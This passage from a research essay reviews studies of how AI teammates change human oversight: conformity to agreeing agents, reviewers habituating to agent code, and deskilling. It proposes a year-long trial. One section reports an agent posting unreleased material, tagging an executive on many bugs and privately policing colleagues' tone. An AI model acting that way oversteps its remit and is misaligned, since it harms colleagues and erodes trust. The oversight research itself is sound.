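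When the AI only offered counterarguments, juniors felt about as safe as they did without AI, but they were less likely to feel marginalized and rated the decision process higher (4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79). One junior said the AI's dissent meant "I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group," a relief close to what an ally gave participants in Asch's conformity experiments.

The private channel backfired. Juniors who had it rated their safety at 3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI, and felt they had less influence and less support from teammates. Interviews suggest this was partly because juniors had expected the AI to get their ideas heard, then watched the seniors ignore them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and by then the discussion might have moved on.

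The experiment shows that participation and safety can move in opposite directions, although the exact numbers are uncertain because each AI condition had only 12 juniors. Juniors with the private channel typed an average of 709 characters, compared with 578 without AI, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Either measure alone would have been misleading, because the safety results suggested that juniors were withdrawing and the typing results suggested that the channel worked.

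It also had little effect on the groups' decisions, which matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. The task had no correct answer, and the juniors were defending a preference the researchers had given them. Someone who knows a figure is wrong may be more persistent and easier to prove right.

Relaying a doubt through the agent has another drawback for the budget team. The program manager's rumor is credible because the manager heard it from people who deal with the foundation. If the agent posts, "Could the foundation change its priorities?", the manager avoids the risk of speaking, but the finance officer will probably take the question for a routine caution because it lacks the manager's authority.

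### Objecting to the AI itself

People seem quite willing to question an AI. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 student teams a hidden-profile task, choosing one of four pilots for an airline. Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 that was given every fact about the candidates. In the rest, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's share of the facts, which led it to recommend the wrong candidate. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but didn't reveal how much information it had.

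Teams with the fully informed Alex chose correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for teams without AI and 29 percent for teams with the partly informed Alex. Guessing among the four candidates would be correct 25 percent of the time.

Teams questioned the partly informed Alex more than twice as often per person as the fully informed one, and followed its advice 41 percent of the time rather than 79 percent. So they did object, and mostly to the adviser that was wrong. But rejecting its recommendation left three other candidates, two of whom were also wrong. Alex's facts were accurate, but Zercher and colleagues think people distrusted those facts because nobody else could confirm them. All eight teams that chose correctly with the partly informed Alex had at least one member who had favored the right candidate before the discussion.

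This is encouraging about whether people speak up, but less so about oversight. An objection such as "I don't trust Alex" protects a team from one mistake, while "the grant letter says June" also shows the team what to do instead. The comparison is also flawed because teams with the partly informed Alex had only two people, so they had one fewer person who could have started with the right answer.

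The teams with the fully informed Alex often dropped their first choices and accepted its advice. That was wise here, but the experiment can't show whether they would have objected if a well-informed AI had made a mistake.

### When several AIs agree

Teams may soon hear from more than one AI agent, and people could then go along with a mistaken majority of machines, as Asch's subjects did with a mistaken majority of people. The evidence on whether people conform to groups of machines is mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews two versions of Asch's experiment with robots, only one of which found significant conformity. In another study it describes, children conformed to robots, while adults tended to resist. Earlier studies reviewed in *Mind in the Machine* (2018) found that people follow human majorities more than virtual ones, but that the difficulty of the task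 and the apparent competence of the majority matter more than whether its members are human.

Line-judging is easy, so these studies may understate the problem in offices. *More Isn't Always Better* notes that people conform less to robots than to humans in simple perceptual tasks, but informational conformity to robots grows when the answer is uncertain, as in judging emotions. Whether a foundation will renew a grant is also uncertain. The question-answering teams described earlier also gave up correct answers much more often when several AIs agreed on a wrong one.

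Watching machines agree with each other may sway people. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* reports an experiment in which watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did.

Agreement between people is often good evidence, because they may have reached the same view separately. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that this doesn't carry over to agents built on the same data, since anyone can add more of them. Suppose three independent advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time. When all three agree, they are right about 98 percent of the time. Three copies of one adviser that always give the same answer are right only 80 percent of the time. A program manager who sees three agents approve the income sheet may decide the doubt isn't worth mentioning, even though the second and third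 approvals added no evidence.

### Challenge and encouragement

Companies designing AI teammates seem to face a trade-off. An AI that challenges people may expose errors but make people feel less safe. An AI that encourages people may improve the conversation but help a wrong answer spread, as when the facilitator in the trial by Córdova and colleagues increased expressions of agreement.

The trade-off matters most for the agent's own mistakes. In an invented example, people notice 60 percent of errors and mention half of those, so the team hears about 30 percent. An agent that challenges people then joins and points out 30 percent of the errors in their work, but people become more guarded and mention only 40 percent of what they notice. The team now hears about 47 percent of the errors in people's work. But if the agent can't detect its own errors, the team hears about only 24 percent of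 those. A rise in total objections could therefore hide a decline in the objections needed to oversee the agent.

The conflict isn't inevitable, though. The AI's counterarguments in Lee and colleagues' experiment didn't noticeably reduce juniors' safety, whereas the contrarian AIs in Yan and colleagues' experiment did. Several differences could explain this. In Lee and colleagues' Korean groups, the AI was labeled as an AI, acknowledged people's views before questioning them and waited eight messages between interventions. The contrarian AIs posed as people, used more negative and moralizing language than the humans did and posted about once every 50 seconds.

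A softer tone may not be enough, because Yan and colleagues found that the AIs' wording explained only a small and statistically insignificant part of the loss of safety. Timing, or having one's ideas challenged repeatedly, may matter more. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* proposes that moderate challenge improves decisions and makes groups want more of it, while too much overloads them until they stop using the AI. This hypothesis fits the groups that grew tired of GPT-3.5's repetition.

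Another option is to have the AI challenge people with their own knowledge. Córdova and colleagues told their devil's advocate to name the group's favorite candidate, pick a rival and argue for the rival using facts known to the person it was addressing. They barred it from inventing facts or saying which ones mattered most. In the budget team, the AI might ask the program manager whether anything they had heard from the foundation counted against the $60,000. Answering a question takes less courage than interrupting, and the warning would still come from the person who had the information.

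### Counting objections to planted errors

None of these experiments measured how often people objected to known errors in a team that included an AI. The experiment outlined earlier, with errors planted in colleagues' and the agent's work, could measure this if researchers also planted errors in figures that the agent wrote and a colleague approved. Everyone would know the agent was an AI. In some teams it would only do its work, in others it would also encourage people, and in the rest it would also challenge them.

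Researchers would need to know which errors each person noticed, because people can't speak up about errors they missed. A team that raises 30 percent of its errors may have noticed 60 percent and mentioned half, or noticed 30 percent and mentioned them all. In the first case, the team needs to make objecting easier, while in the second, its members need to read more carefully. Researchers could use the private flags in that experiment to distinguish these cases, but pressing a button might also make people more likely to speak. To check for this, they could leave the button out for a random half of the teams and compare how many errors each half raised aloud.

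They should also count objections to correct figures, since a team that questions everything will catch the planted errors but waste much of its time. They should record what happened after each objection, including who answered, whether anyone opened the source document, and whether the person who objected spoke up again the next time.

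## Whether the effects fade or build up over time in real workplaces

Most experiments on AI teammates last less than an hour, but the charity's budget team could work with its agent for years. The three employees might learn what the agent does badly and settle into good habits, so that any early harm fades. Or they might slowly become less able to supervise it, because they ask each other fewer questions and work out fewer figures themselves.

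The two predictions call for different precautions. If the harm fades, a company should check most carefully in the first weeks and avoid judging an agent too early. If the harm builds up, oversight is strongest at the start and weakens as people get comfortable. Removing the agent might not restore oversight quickly, because people need time to relearn a skill or get to know a colleague.

A short experiment could easily make the larger of two problems look like the smaller one. In an invented example, one agent reduces a team's output by 8 percent in the first month, and the loss halves every month. Over a year, the team loses about 16 percent of one month's output. Another agent reduces its team's output by 1 percent in the first month, and the loss grows by 1 percentage point every month. That team loses 78 percent of one month's output over the year, although its agent would have looked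 far less harmful in a one-month trial.

### Six minutes with an automated teammate

In the rescue experiment by Nixon and colleagues, the harm appeared at once, but 18 minutes was too short to show whether people would have adapted. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) tested more directly how teams adjust, using a video game called Dash and Dine. Players had one minute per round to collect the ingredients for a recipe. As Kogut explained in a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review, the researchers formed 110 two-person teams and paired them into "firms," whose four players shared a screen and had to avoid bumping into each other.

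After six of the 12 rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in automated player. It wasn't a language model, so it couldn't discuss tactics or explain its actions. But playing alone, it collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3 percent of people did better.

In the first round after the change, teams with the automated player collected 8 percent fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last round. According to Columbia Business School, people playing with the program were worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into other players more often.

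The recovery was less complete than it seems, so it is weaker support for the prediction that teams adapt than it first appears. If everyone had collected as much in a team as they did alone, replacing an average person with the program would have raised a team's total by about 9 percent. Teams that only caught up with the all-human ones were therefore still getting little from their stronger player. The evidence for full recovery also comes from a single one-minute round.

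Trust did not recover along with performance, so a manager who looked only at the last round's score would have missed the problem. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that automation reduced trust in the team and individual effort. They surveyed players halfway through and at the end, by which time the performance gap had closed. Players became more suspicious of the program after playing with it, and 84 percent preferred a human teammate, even though the whole team earned a bonus when it did well.

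Suspicion of an automated teammate might help oversight if it makes people check more, but lower effort would hurt it. The game included no checking, so the experiment can't show which effect matters more. It also can't show how a machine affects trust between two human teammates, because each team with a machine had only one human member.

The effect on neighboring teams bears more directly on human ties. All-human teams that shared a screen with an automated player also did worse in the first round after the change, and their losses accounted for half of the firm's total decline. Any new player might disrupt the neighbors' routines, but an earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI* explains that the researchers also introduced new human players into some firms. Kogut said that only the automated player disrupted the neighboring teams.

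Teams with low or medium skill suffered most, while the best players' teams collected slightly more with the program than before. Kogut therefore suggests introducing AI to the most skilled workers first. This would also help oversight, because skilled workers are more likely to notice the agent's mistakes, at least until they get out of practice.

### Five weeks with two kinds of agent

In the five-week study by Nixon and colleagues, student teams had more time to adapt. Nine of the 17 teams worked with an agent that challenged quick agreement, and the other eight worked with one that drew in quiet members and acknowledged overlooked ideas. After each session, students rated how well their team combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements.

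Teams with the supportive agent started out less satisfied with how they worked together than teams with the challenging agent, but ended up more satisfied. Yet students rated the supportive agent as less helpful in every session. An instructor who compared the two agents after a week, or who asked only whether students found them helpful, would probably have dropped the supportive one.

However, the researchers loosened both agents' instructions after the first session, which may have helped the supportive agent more and so accounted for part of the improvement. Every team had an agent, so the study can't show whether the supportive agent left its teams better or worse off than they would have been with no agent. The teams worked together for only about ten minutes a week, and the analysis covered four of those sessions.

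### An agent in the chats of working teams

The closest look so far at established teams is *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (September 2026), in which Qadri and colleagues studied an agent that a large technology company had placed in more than 20 teams over five months. The agent, called Team Agent, had its own account and could read and write in team chats, documents and bug trackers. It could summarize discussions, file bugs and schedule meetings without being asked. It also gave people private feedback on how they communicated.

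In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, most of them software engineers. They chose some people with good opinions of the agent and some with bad ones. Four had used it for five months and four for a week.

Many of the incidents people described happened because the agent hadn't learned unwritten workplace rules. It commented throughout a set of documents because older versions didn't match newer ones, which one participant said "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning." It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. It posted a link to a poster that its creator wasn't ready to show anyone. When colleagues were having a useful debate, it offered to schedule a meeting for them, and they then had to awkwardly turn down a meeting with each other.

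One participant noticed a change that bears directly on mutual monitoring. When someone asked for help in the chat and the agent replied, colleagues stopped responding, even though the agent wasn't helping. "People don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it," the participant said. In the budget team, the program manager might ask in the channel whether anyone had heard from the foundation. If the agent answered with last year's grant letter, the finance officer might take the question as settled.

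The agent also did things that colleagues had failed to do. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the lead approved it. It traced a bug by a route that one participant thought no human would have tried. It privately told another participant that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and the participant appreciated the correction. These actions contributed to oversight, and a team without the agent might have kept missing the problems.

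Some teams adapted by starting small. One treated the agent like a new employee and gave it low-risk tasks in the team's own chat, where people could correct its mistakes. Other people gave up on it early and ignored it. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they can't tell which reaction is more common, or whether people who were annoyed after a week would have accepted the agent after five months.

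### Private channels without the agent

Some people moved their conversations away from the agent. One participant's colleagues discussed hiring in a side channel because they didn't trust the agent to keep it confidential. Another participant preferred a space without the agent for the sake of autonomy. Several felt watched, particularly after the agent privately criticized someone's tone over a sarcastic joke. One felt they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints.

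A retreat to private chats can weaken oversight even if people speak more freely there. Suppose the program manager and finance officer start a chat without the agent and agree that the $60,000 looks too high. The director sees only the shared channel, where nobody has objected. The agent can't read the private chat either, so it will put the same number in the next draft unless someone corrects it. A manager who counts objections in the shared channel would conclude that the team had few doubts.

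A private channel could also help. People who are reluctant to criticize the agent's work in front of it, or in front of whoever reads its logs, can compare notes there and form a stronger objection, but someone still has to take it to the people who can act on it. The company's agent had a feature that might be a better compromise. People could tag any message to stop the agent from reading it, and their colleagues, including the director, would still see it. However, people who already felt watched might not trust the tag.

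It is unclear how widespread the retreat was. One participant speculated that their team had been using its chat less since the agent arrived, but Qadri and colleagues didn't measure chat use. The study also had no comparison teams. The researchers worked for the same company as the agent's developers, although the developers couldn't see the raw interviews. Researchers could use logs from before and after the agent's arrival to count how often people wrote to each other in the shared chats and check whether that number kept falling.

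### One scanner in two hospitals

Studies of older machines suggest that early friction can settle in very different ways. Stephen Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986) describes how two Massachusetts hospitals introduced CT scanners. Barley observed the radiologists and the technologists who ran the machines, before the scanners arrived and for almost nine months afterward. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells what happened in each hospital.

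The first hospital, which Barley called Suburban, hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT scanning. Within three weeks they were solving problems together. Then five radiologists without CT experience began rotating through the unit. The technologists had to teach them without appearing to, and the radiologists became anxious and blamed the technologists for faults in the equipment. To avoid these encounters, the radiologists withdrew to their office and left the technologists to decide how to produce the scans.

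At the other hospital, Urban, two radiologists had the expertise. They gave the technologists orders without explaining why and sometimes contradicted themselves, so the technologists kept asking what to do. The radiologists took this as a sign that the technologists weren't trying to learn, and controlled them more tightly. Relations improved after the hospital moved four technologists elsewhere and brought in radiologists who were new to CT. Unlike those at Suburban, these radiologists openly asked the technologists for help.

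In both hospitals, differences in expertise affected who asked whom for help, and those exchanges affected who learned, which in turn changed the differences in expertise. Black and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop and found that hospitals probably benefit soonest when doctors and technologists are similarly skilled at operating the machine. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome*, reanalyzed Barley's study and questioned the usual conclusion that one technology had produced two outcomes, so the well-known contrast between the hospitals may be less clear than it is usually presented.

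If AI agents work similarly, the effects could either fade or build up. A budget team whose finance officer explains how to check the agent's figures could get better at checking them every month. A team whose officer is embarrassed not to understand the agent might end up like the radiologists at Suburban, approving results without seeing how they were produced.

The comparison has limits. At Suburban, a radiologist could ask the people down the hall who understood the scanner. Much of the know-how behind an agent's budget may be in the agent, and asking an agent to explain its own mistake is a weaker check than asking a colleague. An agent can also change with every software update, so a team that has learned its weak spots may have to learn them again.

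### Seven months of code review

Software projects record who approved each change, so researchers can track oversight for months without having to question anyone. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used these records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When an AI coding agent proposes a change there, a person can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it. The researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these proposals and who together made 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

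Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Requests for corrections fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and reviewers wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code. The proposals hadn't become smaller, and reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of human-written code fell from about 38 percent in January to 29 percent in June.

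Yu and colleagues think that many reviewers had got used to approving the agents' work and were inspecting it less. This would support the prediction that losses build up. It would also contrast with the usual finding, reported in the review *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024), that trust tends to decline as people discover they had overestimated an AI teammate.

But the agents' code may have deserved more approvals. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and nobody measured the quality of the code. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more without inspecting less, so the drop in comments points to habituation. That argument is weak because reviewers often comment to point out problems, and better code would have fewer of them. They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date, but each reviewer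 gains experience as time passes. Although 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so.

Oversight can also get worse while agents get better, and a company could easily miss the decline. Suppose 20 percent of an agent's changes contain an error and reviewers catch 60 percent of those, so 8 percent of all changes get through with an error. Six months later, the agent makes half as many errors but reviewers catch only 30 percent of them, so 7 percent get through. The finished product is slightly better, although reviewers have become half as good at catching errors. If the agent is then given a kind of problem it handles badly, far more of its errors will reach users than would have at the start.

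If a reviewer becomes careless, there may be no colleague to notice. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a single person usually oversees a coding agent's work. The code may also get harder to check. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have found short-term productivity gains from AI coding tools, while longer-term studies of projects report lasting increases in code complexity and maintenance work.

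### Questions that juniors stop asking

Losing conversations between colleagues may matter more over a year than over an afternoon, because people learn from each other by talking. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared comments by people and AI agents in 278,790 review conversations from 300 software projects. More than 95 percent of the agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. People did this too, but they also asked questions to understand the code and passed on knowledge. A project that let agents take over its reviews might catch just as many defects while its programmers learned less about each other's work.

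There is some evidence that using AI makes people less inclined to ask colleagues for help afterward. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI and to say how likely they would then be to seek a colleague's help. They said they would be less likely to do so after working with AI, especially after brainstorming. The drop was larger for ordinary employees than for managers, and smaller when colleagues could see the AI use in a shared workspace, which is a point in favor of an agent in the team's channel over a private chatbot.

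These were intentions in imagined situations, but if people behave the same way at work, the losses could grow over time. Someone who asks colleagues less often knows less about who can help with what, and so has less reason to ask next time.

Interviews at Anthropic, an AI company, suggest that something like this is already happening. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Many now asked Claude, the company's AI model, questions they would once have asked a colleague. One said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." Some worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. Others said they were learning faster and could now work in areas they used to avoid.

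Anthropic sells the tool its employees were describing, and those employees use AI far more than most people do. The company also relied on their impressions of how things had changed, without earlier interviews for comparison. Still, its usage records show that supervision became less frequent. Over six months, the number of actions Claude's coding tool took in a row before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20.

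### Less practice for future supervisors

Beginners usually learn to spot errors by doing the work, so when a machine does it, a profession can end up with fewer people able to check it. Matt Beane's study of surgical robots, *Shadow Learning* (2019), is the classic example. Beane spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites and interviewed people about training at 13 teaching hospitals.

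In traditional surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so trainees assist and gradually take on more. A surgeon controlling a robot from a console can do most of the operation alone. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice" as a result. At that rate, they would need a decade or more to get as much practice as they would in a year of traditional surgery.

Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, and they did so by bending the rules. They specialized early at the expense of general training, rehearsed outside the operating room, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. These habits weren't forbidden, but they produced narrow specialists and too few experts to meet demand. The hospitals had adapted to the robot well enough to keep operating, but the supply of future experts shrank.

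An AI agent could have a similar effect on the charity. If it drafts every budget, the next finance officer may never have built an income sheet or learned from their own mistakes that grants can end halfway through a year. But a junior employee can practice on last year's budget without endangering a patient, and can ask the agent to explain each step, which a surgical robot can't do. However, the agent could be worse for senior staff. The robot still needs a skilled surgeon to operate it, so the senior surgeon stays in practice, whereas an agent can take over the senior person's work as well.

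A study of colonoscopies suggests that experts can lose skill too, and within months. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to help find polyps. They compared 795 procedures from before the change with 648 from after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

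The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 percent afterward. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the true drop was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and that a clear association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors may have come to expect a machine to point things out, much as the students in the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues waited for announcements.

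The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the centers, such as the workload or the mix of patients. By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues of colonoscopy with AI assistance "a reassuring signal." Whether doctors lose or gain skill may depend on how they use the AI, for instance whether they search for themselves before looking at its marks.

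### A year with and without an agent

On this evidence, people seem to get used to working alongside a machine fairly quickly. The signs that losses build up come from what they do less often as a result, such as checking its output, asking colleagues questions and doing the work themselves. But no study has tracked skill, error-catching and ties between colleagues in the same teams. A trial that did so would need about 140 established teams. A random half would get an agent in their shared channel, and the rest would get one a year later. Everyone could keep using private chatbots, so the comparison would isolate the effect of an AI teammate.

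Using the method outlined earlier, researchers would plant 12 errors per team in colleagues' and the agent's work in the month before the agent arrived and in the first, third, sixth and twelfth months afterward. The errors would have to stay equally hard to spot all year. Otherwise, researchers could mistake improvement in the agents for carelessness in people, as may have happened in the study of code reviewers.

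The two predictions would produce different patterns:

| Measure | If the cost fades | If losses accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, compared with waiting teams | Fewer in month 1, similar by month 12 | Similar in month 1, fewer by month 12 |
| Questions colleagues ask each other | Fall, then recover or level off | Keep falling |
| Trust between colleagues | Dips and recovers | Declines gradually |
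| Errors caught in a week without the agent | As many as before it arrived | Fewer each time |

With 70 teams in each group, the trial would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a change if the gap between groups in the share of errors caught grew or shrank by 10 percentage points from the first month to the last. This assumes that teams catch about 60 percent of errors and don't vary much from month to month for other reasons.

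A week without the agent every three months would test whether people could still do the work themselves. Researchers would also randomly assign new junior employees to teams with and without an agent, then ask them at the end of the year to find mistakes in a budget on their own. A single company might not hire enough juniors for a clear result, so several companies would probably need to take part. Researchers could survey people about their private chats, without reading the messages, to see whether they were avoiding the shared channel.

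After the twelfth month, a random half of the teams with an agent would stop using it for three months. If they caught as many errors as the waiting teams within a few days, they would have lost only the habit of checking, which a company could probably restore with reminders or regular days without the agent. If they still missed more errors after three months, they would have lost knowledge or ties that take longer to rebuild, and a company would have to start protecting those on the day the agent arrived.
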